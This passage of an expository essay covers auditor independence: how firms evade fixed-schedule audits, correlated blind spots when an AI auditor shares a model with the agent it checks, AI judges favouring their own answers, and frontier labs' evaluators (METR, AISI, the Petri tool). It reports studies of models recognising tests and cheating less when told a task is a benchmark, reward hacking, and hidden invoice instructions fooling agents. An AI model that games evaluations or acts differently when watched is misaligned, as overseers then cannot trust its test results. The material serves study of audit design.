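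A firm can exploit timing by reporting its score from two rounds earlier. This brought almost no benefit on average in the simulation because the true score was as likely to rise as to fall, but it would help a firm whose system was steadily getting worse. A firm can also exploit definitions by calculating its score in five ways and reporting the highest, which overstated the score by about 0.045 on average. An audit every third round usually caught this overstatement at the first check.

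Coverage was the most effective of the three. Whenever the firm's true score was low, it cut its sample so that its exaggeration fell within the margin the auditor allowed for chance.

The main result is that a firm can always evade an auditor that follows a fixed schedule and relies only on this margin. The firm can exaggerate in any round the auditor skips, or shrink the sample if the auditor checks every round. The result applies to exaggerations that exceed the margin for a full sample but fall within the margin for a reduced one. Setting a minimum sample size prevents only the shrinking. Burnat and Davidson also tried auditing more often after a suspicious report, which limited simple exaggeration but never caught a firm that had shrunk its sample.

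Shrinking the sample also hides who bears the harm. Burnat and Davidson calculate a total by multiplying the exaggeration by the number of people affected. When the firm cut its sample instead of simply exaggerating, the total for people included in the reports fell from 400 to 39 over the unchecked rounds, while the total for people left out rose from zero to 534 over all rounds. A regulator that looked only at the reported cases would see a large improvement.

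An AI auditor could check every round with little effort, and a minimum sample size could then deal with shrinking coverage. Burnat and Davidson did not test this combination, but their formula implies that with at least 500 cases in every round, an exaggeration of more than about 0.044 would exceed the margin. However, the minimum would also cause false alarms about small firms that honestly have fewer cases.

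However, this works only because the simulated auditor learns the true score whenever it checks. A real auditor would have to draw a fresh sample from the underlying records each time, which would cost far more than having a model reread the firm's report.

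## An AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks

An auditor that draws fresh samples from a firm's records no longer depends on the firm's account of them, but it may still make the same mistakes as the system it checks. In Arslan's supply-chain experiment, agents running on one model blamed the same supplier for nearly every missing record. An auditor running on that model would probably have blamed that supplier too, even if no one had paid or pressured the auditor.

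The purchasing company's two invoice agents have the same problem. If an instruction hidden in an invoice note makes the first one skip a mismatch, the second will probably skip it too, because both run on the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander use "substrate" for the technical parts that two systems can share: the model's family and version, its fine-tuning data, its tools, its safety filters and the computers that host it. Even agents from rival vendors can share some of these. If both fetch invoices through the same connector and it drops every credit note, neither agent will receive them, however different their models are.

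### How much a second check adds

The value of a second agent depends on how often both agents miss the same fault. If the first misses a share *a* of faults, the auditor misses a share *b*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

Chance that both miss = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

When *r* is 0, one agent missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and when *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same faults. If both agents miss the same share *p*, the formula simplifies to *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

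Suppose each agent misses 20 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of faults will get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, that share triples to 12 percent (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). At a correlation of 1, it is 20 percent, and the second agent catches nothing the first missed.

Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. For *n* auditors,

Effective number of auditors = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

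The formula comes from survey statistics, where a pollster learns less about a city from nine people in one household than from nine strangers. Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more auditors at that correlation never raises the total above two. The formula assumes that every pair of auditors is equally correlated, which is only roughly true.

Some faults, such as a hidden instruction that works on a whole model family, may escape every auditor of the same kind. Ghanem and Al-Bander used the correlation between errors in one panel of AI judges to calculate that if each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, about 4.6 percent could escape however many similar reviewers a company adds. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the same correlation could arise just because some faults are harder to spot than others, in which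 case nine reviewers would together miss only 0.94 percent. Data on pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these explanations, because their predictions differ only for panels of three or more.

### Independent programmers with the same bugs

Engineers met this problem decades before language models existed. If several teams write the same program separately and a system uses the majority output, that system should almost never fail, provided the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of that assumption.

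Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

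Programs from both universities shared the bugs, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson attribute such bugs to gaps in the students' mathematics, not to the specification. One explanation they suggest is that certain parts of any problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

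Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of misstating what it had done. The experiment did cover only one small program. Knight and Leveson had concluded that engineers who assume the versions fail independently will overestimate how reliable the system is, not that multiple versions are useless.

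In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the trial cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with a predicted 115. Many of the agents had used the wrong circle when checking whether three points fit inside a given radius. Still, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, largely because good programs outvoted a few very bad ones. A second system can therefore be well worth having even if its errors are correlated with the first's, especially if the first system is poor.

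### Correlated errors across AI models

Using different models only partly reduces the overlap. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44 percent of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30 percent.

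Models also make the same errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even across companies, although they also made fewer errors.

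The closest study to a test of a panel of auditors is *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

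People often disagree about such sentences, so the majority view may not be the only reasonable one. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, and to 2.0 on a separate task with fixed right answers. Human errors were also correlated, though less. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to roughly four to six independent ones.

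It is less clear how much a shared model family adds to the correlation between judges. Kohli found that judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated (about 0.44) than judges from different companies (0.39), but the panel had just two same-company pairs. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. It found a wider gap, 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. An auditor from another vendor will therefore probably catch more, but changing vendors isn't enough to make the auditor independent.

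Voting can also discard a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. An audit department with several AI auditors may do better to have a person review any case on which they disagree, if it can handle the extra false alarms.

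### Whether AI judges favour their own answers

A shared model may also make an auditor too generous towards work that the model itself produced. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. All eight models favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. Differences in quality between answers can't explain this gap, because it compares rankings of the same answer. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly weakened the effect, so hiding authorship doesn't remove the bias.

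Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the self-preference in earlier studies was confusion. A model that can't solve a problem may pick between answers almost at random, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and checked how often the judge chose the replacement. This baseline accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained. On one set of open-ended tasks, the three smallest Qwen models showed no preference for their own inferior answers, but the larger ones did.

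Confusion doesn't easily explain the medical result. A confused judge would rank strong answers too low as well as weak ones too high, yet every model in that study erred in its own favour. A model may rate an answer highly because the answer has the same emphasis, or the same mistakes, as its own would. If purchasing staff use a model to write their explanations for mismatched invoices, an auditor running on the same model could rate those explanations as more convincing than they are.

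### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's three scales record who controls the auditor, what it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence without detection.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares | Who could alter the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | Model, tools and hosting | The audited system itself, among others |
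| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, or the vendor won't disclose the components | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Neither vendor nor tools | The provider, but only before the record enters the log |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with rights of access | Almost nothing: several vendors' models, plus a fixed program for the key checks | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

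The lowest grade decides the overall result because anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. A firm that controls the auditor can get it to approve anything, and a strict, well-paid auditor is no help if it shares the audited system's blind spot or reads falsified records.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested this rule on all 64 combinations of grades in a mathematical model of audits. Averaging the three grades overstated the protection against a determined cheat in 92 percent of combinations, while taking the lowest overstated it in 27 percent. But using only the lowest grade discards useful information. In the model, an internal team with different AI models and the best evidence (grades 1, 3 and 3) detected more in the worst case than an arrangement graded 2 on every scale. Readers should therefore compare audits on all three grades.

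### How tamper-resistant records work

To reach the second grade for evidence, a company has to keep records that nobody can quietly rewrite. The process has four steps:

1. The agent signs a record of each action, such as approving an invoice, with a secret digital key.
2. Software computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. It combines the hashes in pairs, and then combines the results, until a single code, called the root, represents the whole log.
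3. An outside witness keeps a copy of the root.
4. The auditor later recomputes the root from the records. If someone has changed or deleted an entry, the result won't match the witness's copy.

The auditor also checks that each new root extends the previous one, which stops the operator from showing different versions of the log to different people. These checks would expose the purchasing staff if they rewrote the exception log every month.

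The company that hosts the model could still invent an entry before the software computes the root. The top grade therefore requires the agent to run in a protected part of a computer chip, which issues a signed statement of which code is running. The signing key is tied to that statement, so a record with a valid signature must have come from that code.

Even this proves only that the right code ran, not that it behaved correctly. It would not have revealed the payments that TD Bank's software never read. It also requires keeping more personal data for longer, and Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest limiting the strongest protection to the records that the verdict depends on.

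### Where the 5.9 percent figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander used the same mathematical model to estimate how well the purchasing company's internal audit would work, given that the auditor shares a model family with the agent it checks and the logs can be rewritten. In their model, the audit finds and reports 5.9 percent of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices that the first agent missed. It finds none of the cases in which someone rewrote the log or the two agents secretly coordinated, because they assumed that ordinary logs would contain no trace of them.

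The 5.9 percent figure was calculated from assumptions and not measured in a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that each agent misses 10 percent of faults and that 90 percent of those misses have a cause the two agents share. The second agent then catches only 9.9 percent of what the first one missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60 percent of what its agent finds, and 60 percent of 9.9 is 5.9. When they varied the 90 and 60 percent figures, the result ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The calculation leaves out false alarms and any testing the human auditors do themselves.

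The assumed overlap amounts to a correlation of about 0.89, which also looks high compared with the 0.53 that *SynthAVE* measured between judges from the same family. If the correlation in the formula for two agents were 0.53, the second would catch about 42 percent of what the first missed, and the team would report about 25 percent. The judges in *SynthAVE* were checking product labels, which is a different task from auditing, and an instruction written to fool a particular model may well defeat both agents almost every time. But for ordinary errors such as duplicate invoices, 5.9 percent is probably too pessimistic.

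The model is more useful for comparing arrangements. An outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family detects 8.9 percent of most kinds of fault, even with tamper-resistant logs. An internal team with different models and the best evidence detects at least 51.6 percent of every kind. A lower correlation would narrow this gap, but the comparison suggests that a company could waste money on an outside auditor if it doesn't ask what software the auditor runs. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in test systems and measuring how many of them auditors at each grade miss, which would replace the assumed overlap with a measured one.

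### When a shared model amounts to capture

A shared blind spot helps the audited firm whenever it hides a violation, but it is capture only if the firm's influence caused the blind spot. If the two organisations simply bought the same popular model, the result is a shared failure, like the bugs in the students' programs.

The similarity between auditor and system becomes capture when a firm picks the auditor because of it. The firm would need to know which model each auditor uses and be free to choose between them. It could then run its own records through each model and hire the auditor whose model flagged the fewest problems. A firm that can't choose its auditor could instead move its own systems to the auditor's model or use that model to write its reports. The medical rankings suggest that the auditor might judge such reports more leniently, though Roytburg and colleagues' results give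 reason to expect a smaller benefit than early studies implied.

Firms could also unintentionally end up with auditors that use the same model as they do. Suppose most firms in an industry run their systems on one model, and half the auditors use it as well. The auditors that use it will report fewer faults, so their clients will have less reason to replace them, and after some years they may have most of the market. The verdicts would then favour the firms even though every auditor was honest, because the firms chose which auditors stayed in business. American grant recipients were more likely to change auditors after a negative opinion, so this kind of selection happens among human auditors. It is unknown whether it has begun among AI auditors.

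Regulators can make this harder by assigning the auditor and requiring both sides to disclose their models. An ordinary program is a better second check than another language model for questions with a definite answer, such as whether an invoice matches an order, because an instruction hidden in a note doesn't affect the program. Other questions still need human reviewers or a different model.

Existing independence rules largely leave out the auditor's software. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that New York's hiring law and ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for bodies that certify the management of AI systems, cover only an auditor's ties to the firm. An auditor could satisfy either while running on the same model as the system it checks.

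## Frontier AI companies and their evaluators

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have begun using them to check the companies' own safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses how likely its Claude models are to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions, and includes a section in which Claude reviews that assessment.

Claude's review is a small part of the checking. In late 2026, four kinds of checker examine frontier models: the developer's own staff, automated auditing agents the developer runs, private evaluators it invites, and government institutes. The private evaluators include METR, an American nonprofit that works closely with Anthropic. The best-known government tester is probably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department. The table shows how much of each check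 Anthropic controls.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company staff | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's auditing agents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR | Anthropic invites it | METR takes no fee, but Anthropic has supplied free use of its models | Anthropic | METR, though Anthropic can remove confidential information |
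| AISI | The British government | Taxpayers | Anthropic | AISI |

Anthropic grants the access in every row of the table. A court order required Gujarat's plants to be audited, but AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer shares it. A developer could therefore block testing by withholding the model, even if it had no influence over AISI's staff or budget.

### System cards

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long document that describes the tests they ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rates the risk from the model's ability to automate AI research as low and reports that METR's testing produced consistent findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also reports that an external tester's findings agreed with the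 company's, but its summary does not name the tester.

Agreement between a company and its evaluator is weaker evidence when both start from the same test scores, because they will tend to reach the same conclusion even if the scores are wrong. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

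System cards include some unwelcome results. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The card for Opus 5.5 reports that, in one set of tests without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. A company that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to publish that result, but outsiders can't tell which results it left out.

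### How an automated audit works

Testing a model's behaviour by hand is slow, because someone has to invent a situation, build it, run the model and read the transcript. Anthropic released a tool called Petri in October 2025 to automate most of this, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI also runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

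Petri works in five steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. It might ask whether a model working as a bookkeeper will hide an error from its manager.
2. An AI model called the auditor sets the scene. It writes the tested model's background instructions and invents tools for it to use, such as a ledger or an email account.
3. The auditor plays the manager, sends messages and makes up the results when the tested model uses a tool. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another.
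4. A second AI model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.
5. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the seed instructions.

In an early run on 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions, Petri elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. When a developer uses it to audit its own model, the results depend on the developer's choices. The seed instructions set the scope, much as the monitoring scenarios did at TD Bank, so misbehaviour in situations they don't cover receives no score. The developer also picks the auditor and judge models, whose errors may be correlated with the tested model's if all three belong to one family. It also decides what counts as a bad score and which scores to publish.

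The developer can also keep training a model until its scores improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the company's alignment tests.

Petri is open source, so outsiders can change most of these settings. AISI made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people in the industry will see Petri's results as neutral. Anthropic no longer controls the code, but it still configures its own audits.

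An outsider who runs Petri with new scenarios and a judge model from another company comes fairly close to a backcheck, while one who uses the default settings mostly repeats the developer's test. Either way, most outsiders can test only models that are already on sale.

### Making the tests look real

A capable model may recognise that an invented ledger is fake. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, then gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code from products in use. They scored the transcripts with a "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell an audit from real use. In audits for reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score on a task, the average win rate rose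 from 4.6 to 32.8 percent.

The added realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated. That is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the less realistic audits had not missed much cheating. But even the improved audits often looked artificial, and later models seem better at noticing this. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests inside the same software that surrounds the model in real products.

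### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

One finding is that some models suspect they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

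The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in those runs, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and dismiss the idea, or conclude that it is being tested and carry on as usual. If the model raised the question just as often in real work, the figure also wouldn't show that it can tell tests from real work.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the obvious comparison. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in the cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

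Volkswagen wrote that software to pass its tests. An AI model can learn in training to suspect that it is being tested, without anyone wanting it to, and Anthropic has spent some effort making its tests harder to detect. But capture does not require intent. If a company's training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, and its models then behaved better in tests than elsewhere, the verdicts would favour the company.

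It is unclear whether suspicion of being tested makes models look safer, but one small experiment suggests that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single, rather obvious trap.

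By contrast, OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it examined handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. A false explanation moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. A model that guesses wrongly what the evaluators want may therefore look less safe than it is.

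Anthropic has measured how often awareness of a test matters, but apparently not whether it makes the results better or worse. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company's reviewers linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36 percent of Opus 5.5's. The system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, readers don't know whether to adjust the company's safety scores up or down.

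Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. For an AI model, the equivalent is to compare its behavior in tests with records of its real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. But the developer holds most of those records, so an outside evaluator needs the developer's help to make the comparison.

### METR's changing terms at Anthropic

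METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. Their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed no conclusions, but readers had to take METR's word for this.

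In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that the team's six members use company hardware and have desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

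The first large product of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years.

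Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with expanded access, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

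METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic, which has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's August report put the gain in research speed from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Confidential access helped METR see this difference in confidence, which could not be found from the public report alone.

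METR has no fee to lose, so it is safer from the pressure that affected American grant auditors. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and other companies could decline to invite an evaluator that had embarrassed Anthropic. Working beside a company's staff for months might also lead evaluators to adopt its outlook, as Kwak believes happened to bank regulators. METR's published disagreement suggests that neither pressure has silenced it so far.

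### The case for confidential access and the case against

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It prefers to show the evidence to evaluators with the right expertise and no equity in the company, and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this argument and add that the evidence often needs expert interpretation, so publishing it would not by itself let outsiders judge the risk.

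Cotra objects that auditing may be premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could check. If the evidence stays private, she argues, the wider research community cannot develop the standards that auditors would need, and everyone else has to trust a few people's judgment.

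Her argument is strongest where the verdict depends on interpretation. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. An outside expert might read that evidence differently but can't see it. A trusted evaluator's word is stronger evidence on factual questions, such as whether a safeguard was running on a given day.

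Secrecy for safety and secrecy for commercial reasons also deserve different treatment. Instructions that would help someone build a weapon should stay private whoever asks. A company can legitimately want to keep its methods from competitors, but redactions made for that reason can also hide embarrassing facts. At present the company decides what to redact. An outside body could decide instead, or a regulator could at least receive the full version, an option Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases.

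### Testing by governments

A government institute avoids some of these problems because the developer doesn't appoint it or pay its staff. It can still lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. AISI later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, so it had not lost access permanently.

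AISI also had to limit its own work that summer. In one of its cybersecurity tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its evaluations by October.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked when governments should do the checking themselves. They compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear plants. For each, they looked at who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

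Public bodies did more of this work when the information was sensitive, verifying a firm's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and failures could badly harm outsiders. Aviation meets these conditions, and public authorities are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only the auditors. Public bodies also tended to be more involved in industries with few firms.

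Frontier AI resembles aviation on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security and tests that need only a model's answers. Public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for their share of the work, which public budgets and industry fees could fund.

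The comparison describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it works. Aviation authorities may do so much of the checking because it keeps aircraft safe, or because the public demanded it after crashes. The four conditions are a reasonable guide to where a bad audit would do the most harm, but they don't show that a public auditor would be more accurate.

### A proposal for frontier audits

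In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues set out how private audits could become more rigorous. An audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

They define four assurance levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

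- Level 1 matches the best current practice. They recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The leading developers should reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

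METR's ten-day evaluation of Mythos 5.1 looks like Level 1, and the eleven weeks METR spent inside Anthropic went partway to Level 2. On this scale, no frontier developer has had an audit that could rule out serious deception.

The proposal also has safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have a cooling-off period. A nonprofit modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors would check these auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

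Disclosure is probably the weakest of these if auditors are as unaware of their own bias as Moore and colleagues believe. It would also need to cover every contract between the two organisations, including side business like that of China's air-quality operators. Brundage and colleagues consider the question of payment unresolved and call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat's system of paying auditors centrally is one model.

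The proposal would also let an AI system summarise or analyse documents that are too sensitive to share with the auditor. Arslan's AI auditor did much worse with other agents' reports than with the raw documents, so an auditor relying on such summaries would at least need to choose the model that writes them and compare a sample with the originals.

Several of the proposal's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that carry out such evaluations. They know the practical obstacles well, and their field would grow if governments or insurers required audits.

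### Powers in Europe and a dispute in Washington

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models without an invitation from the developer, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can do so when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

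This power changes who grants access, which neither METR nor AISI can do. But it is of little use without people able to exercise it, and those who know how to test frontier models often work for the developers or for evaluators the developers invite.

In the United States, the argument is partly over who may act as an evaluator. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

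Licensing would let the government remove lenient evaluators. Without it, a developer could hire a newcomer with no reputation to protect. But few organisations can do this work yet, and a slow licensing process could shrink the pool further. Certification did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, so licensing AI evaluators would probably achieve little unless the licensing body also repeated some of the evaluators' tests.

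## Courts and statutes that treat a check as proof

A licensing body that doubts an AI evaluator could repeat some of its tests, but a judge rarely can. The judge has to decide how far to trust a check that one side in the case has already made or paid for. American judges have faced this problem since 2009 with software that interprets DNA. Their decisions help show whether courts defer to software and its audits as they deferred to employers' grievance procedures.

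### What forensic DNA software computes

A swab from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people, some of it degraded or present only in traces. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's DNA profile explains such a mixture, and reports the answer as a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed / probability of the same evidence if the suspect did not

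For a three-person mixture, the software might compare "the suspect and two unknown people" with "three unknown people". A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if he did not. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence in the case, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to 1. A ratio below 1 means the evidence is more probable if he did not contribute.

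The result also depends on the laboratory analyst, who prepares the samples and tells the software how many people's DNA the mixture seems to contain, which is often hard to judge. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, report that 91 American laboratories were using STRmix, one of the two leading programs, by March 2025. Its makers say it has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

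### How judges use validation studies

Before a laboratory uses the software in real cases, it must run an internal validation study, which tests the software on samples whose contributors the laboratory already knows. One aim is to establish an operational range, the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown acceptable results. Jin and colleagues treat these studies as audits. The studies are closest to first-party audits, since the laboratory is checking a system it wants to use.

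Some judges have read the studies closely. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. In *U.S. v. Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others for similar reasons. Unlike Edelman's deferential judges, these judges looked at what the procedure covered before relying on it.

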